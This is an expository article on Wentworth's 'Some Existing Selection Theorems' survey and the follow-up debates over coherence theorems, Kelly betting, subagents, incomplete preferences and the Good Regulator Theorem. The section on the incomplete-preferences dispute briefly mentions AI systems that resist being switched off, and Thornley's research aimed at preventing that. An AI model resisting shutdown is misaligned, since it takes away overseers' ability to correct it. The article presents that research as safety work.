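# John Wentworth's survey "Some Existing Selection Theorems" and what became of its research agenda

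## What is a selection theorem, and what did the survey collect?

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about which kinds of agent a selection process favours across a broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning system, or a market that drives out traders who lose money. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), introduced the term in September 2021. Several of the results he had in mind were decades old. He proposed treating them as partial answers to the same question, what an agent is, and then looking for better answers.

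He did this in three posts on the forum LessWrong. The first, johnswentworth (2021), *Selection Theorems*, appeared on 28 September and set out the programme's definitions, the reasons to care about it, and ways for newcomers to contribute. The survey, "Some Existing Selection Theorems", followed on 30 September. The third, johnswentworth (2021), *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, appeared on 1 October and listed conjectures he hoped somebody would prove.

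The survey is the most modest of the three. Wentworth wrote it for people who might join the programme and described its entries as "link-heavy hooks and idea generators". It has no self-contained proofs, and most of the argument is in the linked material. When the host of the podcast AXRP brought up selection theorems in episode 15 (2022), an interview about Wentworth's research, Wentworth replied "that was a bad name" and restated the idea as a search for general properties of systems produced by selection.

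### The parts of an agent

Wentworth came to the subject partly through the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. As he explained on the AXRP podcast, sensor molecules on the cell's surface gain phosphate groups when they meet sugar and lose them at a regular rate. An adaptation mechanism returns the number of phosphate groups to its baseline whenever the sugar concentration is steady, so the number tracks whether the concentration is rising or falling. The cell keeps swimming if it is rising, but otherwise stops, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction if it is falling.

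Biologists routinely describe this as gathering information, modelling the surroundings and making decisions. But the models they write down are dynamical systems with no term for a belief or a goal. Wentworth wanted mathematics that would get from the dynamical systems to the verbal description.

He calls the missing description the agent's type signature, a term from programming, where a function's type describes its inputs and outputs. It has three parts. The representation is the set of data structures that make up the agent; for the bacterium, this might be a probability that it is heading towards sugar, plus some scoring of outcomes. The interfaces are the inputs (sensor readings), the outputs (swimming or tumbling), and whatever the scoring takes as its input, which might be sugar absorbed or offspring. The embedding is how the representation and interfaces relate to the physical cell.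 The phosphate count is an obvious candidate for what carries the probability, but somebody has to show that it does.

A selection theorem typically assumes some parts of an agent's type signature and derives others. The coherence theorems, the best-known family in the survey, assume that the agent interacts with its environment only through well-defined bets, and derive a utility function and a probability distribution. They show only that the agent behaves as if it had these two components, so they provide very little information about embedding, or what the agent looks like inside.

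The same bacterium can illustrate the decision theory that the survey takes for granted. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by probability. Suppose the cell's utility is the amount of sugar it gets. In this invented example, swimming on gets it 4 units if it is heading up the gradient and 0 if it is heading down, while tumbling gets it 1.5 either way. If the probability of heading up is *p*, swimming on has an expected utility of 4*p*, so a cell that maximizes expected utility swims on whenever *p* exceeds 0.375.

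Bayesian updating is the rule for revising *p* on new evidence. Suppose the sensor reads "rising" 70% of the time when the cell heads up and 30% of the time when it heads down. If *p* starts at 0.5, one "rising" reading moves it to (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7, and one "falling" reading moves it to 0.3. The cell should swim after a "rising" reading and tumble after a "falling" one.

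Suppose the cell is wired backwards, so that it tumbles when the signal is good and swims when it is bad. It averages 2.25 units when heading up and 0.45 when heading down, compared with 3.25 and 1.05 for the correctly wired cell. The backwards strategy is dominated, which means that some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Showing this requires no assumption about how likely each direction is, so dominance appeals to people who want to derive an agent's beliefs instead of assuming them. Abram Demski points out in *Complete Class* that dominance is the economist's idea of a Pareto improvement (a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off), with possible worlds in place of people.

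Calling a system a utility maximizer can be trivial, since with enough freedom in choosing the utility function, one can describe anything that way. In the comments under his third post, Wentworth asked for an account on which calling *E. coli* an approximate maximizer of expected utility is a substantive claim, true of the bacterium and false of a rock.

### The six entries

| Entry | What selection favours | Conclusion about the agent | Did Wentworth count it as a selection theorem? |
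|---|---|---|---|
| Gooder Regulator Theorem | Good control of an outcome, using a model that stores little information | The best model is equivalent to a Bayesian probability distribution over the states of the system | Yes |
| Coherence theorems | Strategies that no other strategy dominates | It behaves as a Bayesian expected utility maximizer | Yes |
| Kelly criterion | The highest long-run growth of wealth over repeated, independent bets | It maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth | Yes, and one "specifically about selection" |
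| Subagents | Undominated strategies, in systems with internal state | It has several utility functions and trades them off without waste | Yes, though he had a proof only for the version without probabilities |
| Instrumental convergence and power-seeking | Optimal strategies for most goals | It tends to take similar, power-seeking actions | No; a possible route to a money-like yardstick where no money exists |
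| Description length minimization | Steering the world into a smaller set of states | Maximizing utility is equivalent to compressing information under a fixed encoding | Only as a "very weak" one |

The list is weighted toward betting. The coherence theorems, the Kelly criterion and the subagents argument all start from an agent that places bets, and the power-seeking entry is included because it might extend the betting results to settings without money. Only the Gooder Regulator Theorem gives any information about what is inside the agent.

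Wentworth named two omissions from the survey, radical probabilism and logical inductors, and invited readers to suggest more. Radical probabilism is the view that a rational agent may revise its beliefs without becoming certain of any new observation. Logical inductors are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. The original paper on logical inductors built one as a market, and Wentworth reports that he had already extended this to show that every logical inductor behaves like some market.

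Readers suggested other selection theorems, some more seriously than others. One proposed einselection, the physicist Wojciech Zurek's account of why some quantum states persist while others do not. In a comment on the first post, Linda Linsefors offered a paper she had written with Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell. They placed learning algorithms designed for simple repeated choices in environments where the payoff depends on both the action the agent takes and the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Wentworth at once called it "definitely a selection theorem".

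The most substantial addition went by the name of Critch's "Futarchy" theorem. The name is Demski's joke, from *Complete Class*; futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to vote on values and bet on beliefs. The paper behind it is by Critch (2017), *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and it concerns two people with different goals and different beliefs who build one machine to act for both. Critch asks which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would serve one person better without serving the other worse. The answer is that at each step the machine must choose the action that maximizes

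$$w_1 P_1 E_1[U_1] + w_2 P_2 E_2[U_2]$$

for some fixed starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Here $E_j[U_j]$ is person *j*'s expected utility by *j*'s own beliefs, and $P_j$ is the probability that those beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far. Whoever predicts better gains influence over what the machine pursues.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure of green. If the robot gives everything to Alice on red and everything to Bob on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from an even split. A robot that keeps the weights fixed after seeing the colour can't do this. It always splits the cake if the weights are between one third and two thirds, and always gives the whole cake to the same person if the weights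 are more lopsided. In effect, Alice and Bob bet their influence over the robot, which Demski concedes is harsh as a system of government. As a selection theorem, Critch's result is similar to the subagents entry, but it also covers differing beliefs, which Wentworth's proof left out.

### From "dominated" to "selected against"

Most of these theorems show that any design without the stated type signature is dominated, but they don't refer to a selection process. The survey makes the connection to selection in a couple of sentences. The space of strategies must be rich enough to contain the better one, the selection process must be able to find it, and the theorem's assumptions must fit that process. Wentworth argued that if these conditions hold, selection should produce something close to the predicted agent.

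Evolutionary game theorists have studied this step since at least 1980, and what they found is less tidy. The friendly case is the replicator dynamics, the standard model of selection without mutation. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, $F_i$ its payoff and $\bar F$ the average payoff, then

$$\dot x_i = x_i (F_i - \bar F).$$

Suppose strategy *j* always earns more than strategy *i*, whatever everyone else is doing. The logarithm of the ratio $x_i / x_j$ then changes at the rate $F_i - F_j$, which stays below some fixed negative number, so the ratio shrinks to zero. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* states the general theorem with one condition, that every strategy is present at the start. The condition is needed because a share of zero stays at zero under the replicator dynamics. Backwards-wired bacteria die out if the dish also holds some correctly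 wired ones, but the dynamics can't introduce the correct wiring if it is absent.

So the process needs a way to produce new strategies, but the guarantee can then fail. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) proved in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* that any deterministic evolutionary dynamic that meets four mild requirements fails to eliminate strictly dominated strategies in some games. One requirement is that a best response nobody is using should enter the population. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, attribute the failure to an advantage that such dynamics give rare strategies. As a dominated strategy becomes rarer, this advantage grows until it offsets the strategy's lower payoff.

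Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that copying can have the same effect if agents sometimes look at several others before choosing whom to copy. In their simplest case, two strategies have identical payoffs and the copying rule favours the rarer one, so the population settles at half and half. If one payoff is then made slightly lower, most populations still settle near that split, and the dominated strategy remains in regular use. This case relies on agents who never compare their own payoff directly with the one they might copy. When they do compare, the dominated strategy survives only if the population keeps cycling, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors with a slightly inferior copy of Scissors added.

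This is a problem for the survey's inference, because the ability to discover new designs, which Wentworth needs, is among the properties that break the guarantee. The problem isn't fatal, because the counterexamples depend on frequencies as well as payoffs, and the more robust ones need payoffs that keep shifting, through the population's own cycles or an oscillating environment. Those conditions seem more typical of a market or an ecosystem than of one neural network trained on a fixed objective. However, these results concern strategies that do worse in every case, whereas dominance as defined above requires a loss in only one. If that case never comes up, selection exerts no pressure against the dominated strategy.

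Adam Shimi, who was studying how alignment researchers produce knowledge, examined the same step in October 2021. Shimi separates selection mechanisms, such as natural selection, from selection criteria, such as "no other strategy dominates this one". Existing theorems mostly use criteria, which researchers tend to find by starting from a kind of behaviour and working back to the condition that singles it out. Anyone applying such a theorem therefore still has to show that a real process imposes the criterion. The environment matters too, since a coherence theorem applies only if the agent encounters the bets that would penalise its mistakes. Assuming a wider range of situations therefore makes a theorem easier to prove but harder to apply.

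Shimi also observed that the existing results constrain only behaviour, while Wentworth wanted results about internal structure, such as a separate world model. Shimi expected at most probabilistic guarantees about structure, since a selection process will sometimes produce an ad hoc design that works well without it. A supporter can test such a guarantee by sampling agents that the process favours and counting how many have the predicted structure. A critic can show that agents without it are just as easy to find, or that the sample differs from what the real process produces. Shimi flagged the last step, working out what the theorem's conclusion means in a particular real system, as an open problem.

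### What the theorems would be useful for

Wentworth's first post claimed that sufficiently good selection theorems would get researchers most of the way through the hardest parts of alignment. Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, asked in the comments how that would work. Shah could imagine a theorem showing that alignment happens by default, but he couldn't see how theorems would lead quickly to a solution if it doesn't.

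johnswentworth gave two answers. The larger one concerned human values. Attempts to infer what people want from what they do run into a shortage of assumptions, because too many combinations of goals and errors fit the same behaviour. Natural selection produced humans, so theorems about selected agents could supply assumptions with some grounding. The other answer concerned trained AI systems that might contain goal-pursuing processes nobody intended. Theorems could indicate when to expect such inner agents and what to search for inside the network. At present, he wrote, "we don't even understand what kind-of-thing we're supposed to look for".

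The exchange also changed Shah's summary. His first draft treated the theorems as predictions about AI systems that people will build. Wentworth's first priority was understanding humans, and his second was the properties that developers select for by accident. He then defended the form of this argument: evolution favours undominated agents, and undominated agents maximize expected utility, so humans should maximize expected utility. Humans don't, which Wentworth attributed to hidden assumptions in the coherence theorems. In his revision, Shah named one of these assumptions, that the agent has no internal state, and Wentworth added that agents trained by machine learning often have internal state too. The evolutionary results also allow another explanation, that natural selection never removed the dominated behaviour.

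Shah also had an older reservation, which was that coherence arguments establish little without a further assumption, such as that there is some resource the agent does not value for its own sake. Shah still thought the programme could plausibly improve our understanding of how AI systems will behave or how to infer human values, and rated it above other alignment research proposals. But Shah was personally more excited about studying particular paths by which people might develop advanced AI.

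## What do the survey's betting results prove about goals and beliefs?

The most familiar betting argument concerns only an agent's beliefs. Suppose a gambler pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1.00 if it rains tomorrow, and another 0.60 for a ticket worth 1.00 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the gambler spends 1.20 to receive 1.00 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable on its own but together guaranteed to lose money.

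A gambler who values each ticket at 0.40, and will sell at that price, also loses money, since a bookmaker can buy both for 0.80 and collect 1.00. The gambler avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to 1. If the prices express degrees of belief, this requirement is one of the laws of probability, and similar bets establish the others.

The other theorems in the family involve goals or whole markets. By the complete class theorem, a rule for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that rules out no possibility. Savage's theorem derives both a probability distribution and a utility function from preferences among uncertain options, provided those preferences satisfy a list of axioms. By the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, market prices allow no riskless profit exactly when some probability distribution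 makes every price equal to the asset's expected discounted payoff.

Wentworth warned in the survey that these results rest on assumptions that often go unstated. They require well-defined bets, an agent without internal state, and something like money in which to measure gains and losses. Internal state causes trouble because it can make sensible trades look foolish. A hungry person might pay 5 for a sandwich and then, after lunch, sell an identical one for 1. An observer who ignored hunger would conclude that anyone could exploit this trader. Wentworth also mentioned a vaguer assumption, "something to do with self-prediction". He may have been thinking of problems like a bet on the agent's own next action, which the agent can settle either way.

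### The Kelly criterion

The Kelly criterion is more specific about what the agent pursues. Suppose a gambler repeatedly bets at even odds, wins with probability 0.6, and stakes the same fraction *f* of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many rounds, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth settles at

$$g(f) = 0.6 \ln(1+f) + 0.4 \ln(1-f).$$

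This is highest where 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2, so the gambler should stake 20% of current wealth each time. The table compares this with larger stakes for a gambler who starts with 1 unit.

| Stake | Log growth per round | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average wealth after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.020 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | −0.034 | 0.03 | 2.6 |
| 100% | Ruin at the first loss | 0 | 6.2 |

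Staking everything gives the highest average, but only the 0.6% of gamblers who win ten times in a row have anything left, with 1,024 units each.

This is why Wentworth found the entry special. It doesn't imply that a gambler ought to care about the logarithm of wealth, and someone who wants the highest average wealth can bet everything without being inconsistent. But the money in the market will eventually belong to people who bet as Kelly prescribes.

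The result holds only if bets are independent and repeated many times, and gamblers can stake up to their total wealth. A gambler with a salary can go broke and start again, which changes the calculation. Selection is also slow near the optimum. The wealth of someone who stakes 10% of it still grows at 0.015 a round, and the Kelly bettor needs nearly 400 shared bets to have about a five-in-six chance of being ahead.

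Kelly betting also selects among beliefs. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) works out what happens when everyone in a market bets this way. For example, two traders, Ann and Ben, each hold half the wealth. Ann gives an event a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.4. They trade tickets that pay 1 if the event happens, and their orders match at a price of 0.6, the average of their probabilities weighted by wealth. Ann stakes half her wealth on the event, and Ben stakes a third of his against it. If it happens, Ann ends up with two thirds of all the wealth, and the price for the next such event is 0.67. If it doesn't, she ends up with a quarter of the wealth, and the next price is 0.5.

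A Bayesian who starts out thinking Ann's and Ben's forecasts are equally likely to be right would give Ann's a probability of two thirds if the event happens and a quarter if it doesn't. The Bayesian's next forecast would be 0.67 or 0.5, respectively, the same as the market's. So the market updates like a Bayesian, although neither trader has changed their mind. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs. When the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth closely matched the corresponding Bayesian distribution.

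They also proved a bound that holds for any sequence of outcomes. A forecaster's score is the sum of ln(1/*p*) over the outcomes, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. The market's score exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For Ann and Ben, the gap is at most 0.69, however long they trade. But the price always lies between their two beliefs, so even if the event's true frequency is 0.1, the price can't fall below 0.4.

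Many gamblers stake less than the Kelly amount, and their bets can be explained in more than one way. If Ann cautiously stakes half the Kelly amount, she bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor who assigns a probability of 0.7, halfway between Ann's own probability and the market's price. Her bets alone don't reveal whether she is cautious or has partly deferred to the market. The theorem identifies a way of betting that survives, but more than one combination of goals and beliefs can produce it.

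### Why a market might need several utility functions

Wentworth became interested in subagents by asking what utility function a financial market maximizes. The coherence theorems seem to imply that it maximizes one if nobody can reliably take money from it. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he concluded that a market need not have a utility function. He explained on AXRP that the trades a market will accept depend on how wealth is distributed inside it, and therefore on its history.

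He didn't have a numerical example to hand, but one can be built. Suppose one trader always keeps two thirds of her wealth in Apple shares and one third in Google, and another trader does the reverse. Together they hold 150 shares of each. If they are equally rich, the shares trade one for one. If earlier trading left the first trader with four fifths of the wealth, one Apple share is worth 1.5 Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, but it will accept different trades, so no utility function over those holdings can describe it. Wealth also moved between Ann and Ben, but it tracked evidence about the event, as a Bayesian's probabilities would.

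The distribution of wealth is part of the market's internal state, and the market can't choose it because no trader will voluntarily give wealth to another. Wentworth treated this as a case of incomplete preferences. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would swap one option for the other for a penny, but an agent whose preferences don't cover the pair may still refuse.

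Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later gave a convenient example in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Two people, John and David, have to share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

The pair will swap mushroom for pepperoni and refuse every other swap. No single utility function represents these preferences. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would equal both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni has to be higher than mushroom. Yet no series of swaps they accept leads back to where they started, so nobody can take their money through a cycle of trades.

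The 2019 argument generalizes this. If there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, there is always a committee whose unanimous decisions reproduce those preferences. The proof does not cover uncertainty, and Wentworth called the version with probabilities "a wide-open problem".

Uncertainty creates another problem for incomplete preferences. Suppose the committee's two members can either take an outcome worth 1 to each of them or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 3 and which gets 0. Each expects 1.5 from the coin, so both choose it, although they wouldn't unanimously choose either of its results over the certain outcome. Some theorists regard that as irrational. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough set of options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both a principle that forbids such choices and the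 standard axiom of Independence, by which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which is better.

### The dispute over incomplete preferences

For about fifteen years, AI safety researchers had repeated the claim that any agent which can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will, in some situation, pursue a dominated strategy. In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, disputed this in *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley went through the theorems that people cite for the claim and found that none of them implies it. Dutch books constrain beliefs but not preferences. Dominated strategies don't appear in Savage's theorem. They do appear in the complete class theorem, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

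Several readers objected to the title because there are theorems about coherence in a looser sense. Their objection doesn't affect the main point, that completeness needs a separate argument. The usual argument is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with less than it started with. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B, and another between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It may trade A for B, then B for A−.

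Thornley replied that the agent doesn't have to. It can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it then refuses to trade B for A−, which it didn't prefer to B anyway. Thornley proved that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

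A footnote in the same post identified a flaw in Wentworth's veto rule. Suppose John and David have mushroom. Someone offers them anchovy for it and will then offer pepperoni for the anchovy. John vetoes the first swap, so they keep mushroom when they could have had pepperoni, which both prefer.

Four months later, Wentworth and Lorell based a retraction on this kind of case. Wentworth credited Nate Soares with persuading him that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. The question had become more pressing because Thornley hoped to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems that don't resist being switched off, a proposal that *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) explains at length.

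*Why Not Subagents?* argues that John and David would do better to sign a contract. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and can then swap mushroom for anchovy, and later anchovy for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they stay with whatever they started with. Under the contract, John gives up his veto on the first swap, and David tosses a coin to decide whether to give up his on the second. They still end up with anchovy half the time, but the other half they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. John's expected utility rises from 1.5 to 2, and David's from 2 to 2.5. The coin is necessary because if David gave up his veto outright, they would always get pepperoni, and his expected utility would stay at 2.

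Wentworth and Lorell argued that such a contract exists whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has gaps between each of them and a third. If there is no such trio, one can treat the remaining gaps as indifference, and the agent is already a utility maximizer. They concluded that an undominated strategy implies utility maximization after all. They also argued that if traders in a market haven't reached such contracts, someone could make money by arranging them.

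Wentworth and Lorell presented this as a sketch and listed weaknesses in it. John and David have to agree about which swaps are likely. They also ignore the future when they veto a swap but plan for it when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell defended the argument by saying that evolution, a designer or a training process might fix a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. Selection theorems are meant to cover that situation, so the argument fits the survey better than it fits a debate about rationality.

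Thornley answered that an agent that can see both swaps coming doesn't need the contract. It can rule out any plan that is worse than another available plan and otherwise choose freely. Starting from mushroom, it would accept anchovy and then either keep it or go on to pepperoni. Its preferences stay incomplete, and it never ends up with mushroom. However, such an agent no longer behaves like the committee, because John can't block a swap that might leave him with anchovy.

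For short-sighted agents, Thornley argued that completing the preferences helps only if the environment presents some opportunities more often than others. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of something better than A, and the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of something better than B. Whichever it commits to, it misses an improvement half the time. So the contract argument depends on facts about the environment that the dominance argument was supposed to do without.

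Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) then supplied proofs for the agents with foresight. Under Petersen's rule, the agent looks at the plans it now finds acceptable and discards any that were worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. An agent that follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

Petersen also considered whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, since each choice restricts later ones, a process called trammelling. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could permissibly have chosen either at the start. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent settles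 everything when it picks its first plan.

That objection is partly right if only behaviour matters, since an observer sees the agent carry out one plan and can often find a utility function that fits it. But it doesn't show that selection produces complete preferences. Petersen's agent and a utility maximizer are both undominated, so selection against dominated strategies wouldn't by itself favour either. Selection might favour the maximizer for being simpler, but none of these theorems measures simplicity. Training data could also push agents toward complete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes developers for collecting preference data by making people choose between alternatives, without letting them say that the alternatives are incomparable.

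Both sides agree that the short-sighted veto rule can be dominated. The 2019 argument therefore loses its main reason for treating committees as the natural description of undominated systems. A committee can still describe a system whose members cannot make binding contracts.

### A coherence theorem about final states

In 2024 Wentworth tried to state more exactly what coherence requires. He began in April, in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, with programs that plan by storing the best score they can reach from each position. In his example, a player has ten turns to change a number between 0 and 99, and the score depends only on the final number. From 23, the player can move to 22, 25 or 70, or stay put. The value stored for 23 on turn 5 must therefore equal the highest of the values stored for those four numbers on turn 6. This holds whatever score each final number earns, so an observer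 can find errors in a planner's stored values without knowing its goal.

In August he turned to the choices themselves, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. The setting is a world without chance, in which an agent moves from state to state and only the final state has value. Working backwards, the value of state *S* at time *t* is

$$V[S,t] = \max_{S'} V[S',t+1],$$

where $S'$ ranges over the states within one move of *S*. An optimal agent always moves to a state with the highest value in reach. If it sometimes picks A over B and, at the same time step but from another starting point, picks B over A, then A and B must have equal value. So must the final states to which they lead. The theorem says that an agent's choices are optimal only for the trivial goal, on which every final state is equally good, exactly when a chain of such reversals connects all the final states.

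For the pizza, the theorem's result depends on which swaps the environment allows. If John and David can swap any topping for any other at every step, their choices are optimal for a goal that ranks pepperoni and anchovy equal and mushroom lower. If they can swap only mushroom with anchovy and anchovy with pepperoni, they never swap at all. With two steps left, they could have reached any topping from any other, so their choices fit only the trivial goal.

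The theorem also partly answers the complaint that everything maximizes some utility function. The complaint is correct if utility can depend on every step along the way, but not if it depends only on the final state, at least where the system had alternatives. For example, an object that stays put wherever it starts, when it could have gone anywhere, is optimal only for a utility function that values all final states equally. But a reader pointed out that the result rules nothing out in a world where paths branch and never rejoin, because the path the agent takes is then the only way to reach its final state.

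In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth called this theorem "currently the best illustration of how coherence theorems should work". It has no uncertainty, so it derives goals without beliefs, and the proof breaks down if the agent can't fully observe the current state. The theorem also requires the agent's choices to depend only on the time and the current state, so it doesn't cover Thornley's and Petersen's agents, whose choices depend on options they had earlier, unless the state includes that history. In 2021, Wentworth had named internal state as a problem for the coherence theorems, and it is still a problem for this one.

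## Must a successful agent contain a model of the world?

The betting results show at most that an agent behaves as if it had beliefs. The claim that a successful agent needs an actual model of its surroundings comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) announced a proof that any regulator "maximally both successful and simple must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". Isomorphic systems have the same structure, so on this account even a good thermostat is a kind of model of the house whose temperature it controls.

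More than 1,700 works cite the paper, according to Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), but readers still disagree about what it proves. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on its notation and wrote down a guess at what the theorem should be.

### What the Good Regulator Theorem proves

Suppose a controller sets a heater according to the outdoor temperature. The outdoor temperature is the system's state *S*, the heater setting is the response *R*, and the room temperature is the outcome *Z*. Conant and Ashby count the controller as successful if the room temperature has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when the outcome never varies.

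On freezing days, the controller might heat the room sometimes to 19 degrees and sometimes to 20. If 20 is the more common room temperature over the whole year, always choosing 20 on freezing days would make the room temperature more predictable. The best controller therefore produces the same room temperature whenever the outdoor temperature is the same. If several heater settings would produce that room temperature, the simplest controller always uses the same one. It therefore follows a fixed rule that assigns a heater setting to each outdoor temperature, and this rule is the "model" in the paper's title.

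Wentworth criticized the argument in February 2021, in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. He objected that the proof gives the controller the state directly, so the controller never has to infer anything. A device can count as a model if it merely passes on its input, or if it responds the same way to every state when that is optimal.

A reader of Wentworth's post added that a predictable outcome can be a bad one, and gave the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage and where cleaning them works only some of the time. A regulator that does nothing makes the outcome more predictable, so it counts as the better one. Another reader replied that Conant and Ashby had openly defined success this way. Wentworth showed how to turn a problem about utility into one about entropy by attaching more random coin tosses to worse outcomes, but he conceded that the original proof doesn't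 work with this construction.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth's own version uses expected utility and gives the regulator only imperfect information about *S*, in the form of data *X*. If two sets of data lead to the same probabilities for *S*, they pose the same decision problem, so a regulator with no needless variation responds identically to both. It behaves as though it had computed the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities for *S* after updating on *X*) and then discarded the data. Wentworth was unsure whether this also held for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for regulators that minimize entropy with imperfect knowledge.

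This is still a claim about behaviour. To draw a conclusion about the regulator's internal structure, Wentworth added a memory (*M*) and further information (*Y*), which arrives later and determines the task. For example, a farmer reads the barometer in the evening (*X*) to judge whether it will rain the next day (*S*). She leaves herself a note (*M*) and forgets everything else. In the morning she learns which job is due (*Y*) and uses the note to decide whether to do it (*R*). The outcome (*Z*) depends on the job, her decision and the weather.

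Suppose a fence is worth painting only if the chance of rain is below 50%. If painting is the only job that ever comes up, the note needs just a yes or a no. If she might also have to cut hay, which is worth doing only below 20%, the note has to distinguish three ranges. With enough possible jobs, any two different chances of rain call for different decisions about at least one of them, so the note must record the exact chance. But it needn't record anything else, because two evenings with different readings and the same chance of rain call for the same decisions. The shortest sufficient note therefore satisfies

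$$M(X) = M(X') \iff P[S \mid X] = P[S \mid X'].$$

This is the Gooder Regulator Theorem. The note must contain at least the posterior because it has to serve many different jobs, and it contains nothing more because it has to be short. If length didn't matter, the farmer could copy out the barometer readings and make her forecast in the morning, so the note would contain no forecast.

The theorem also requires optimal decisions and a single memory through which all the earlier information must pass. This bottleneck is artificial, since the theorem doesn't explain why an agent would have one. Wentworth acknowledged in the survey that he had assumed this arrangement of parts, and that the theorem only justifies labelling one of them the model. In the comments on the earlier post, readers applied the theorem to neural networks, with the training data as *X*, the network's weights as *M* and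 a new input as *Y*. Wentworth thought this was basically right, but said that each architecture would need careful setup. The theorem fits neural networks only loosely, because ordinary training doesn't require the weights to hold as little information as possible.

Wentworth also noted that the theorem doesn't specify how the memory encodes the posterior. Instead of a probability, the farmer could write down a list of decisions, such as "paint the fence" and "leave the hay". With enough possible jobs, the list and the probability determine each other, so both notes satisfy the theorem, even though only the probability looks like a model of the weather. Wentworth told a reader that the result was a side project, and that he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment.

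### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Later theorems drop the bottleneck and describe what an observer could work out from the agent's choices alone. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent which copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, including the effects of interventions. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the goals.

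The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent is a policy, a deterministic rule that chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or several such sequences joined by "or". A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of depth at most *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. A world model here is an estimate of all the transition probabilities.

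To recover one of these probabilities, an observer gives the agent an either-or goal. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a sticky button works. A robot has to press the button ten times, but it starts by raising one arm, which is in effect a bet on how many presses will work. It succeeds if it raised its left arm and the button works at most *k* times, or if it raised its right arm and the button works more than *k* times.

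If the button works 30% of the time, the chance that it works at most twice in ten tries is 0.38, and the chance of at most three times is 0.65. As *k* rises, an optimal robot therefore switches from right to left at *k* = 3, and the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. An imperfect robot must also switch at *k* = 3 if its failure rate is below 0.38.

Richens and colleagues proved that the error of such estimates satisfies

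$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

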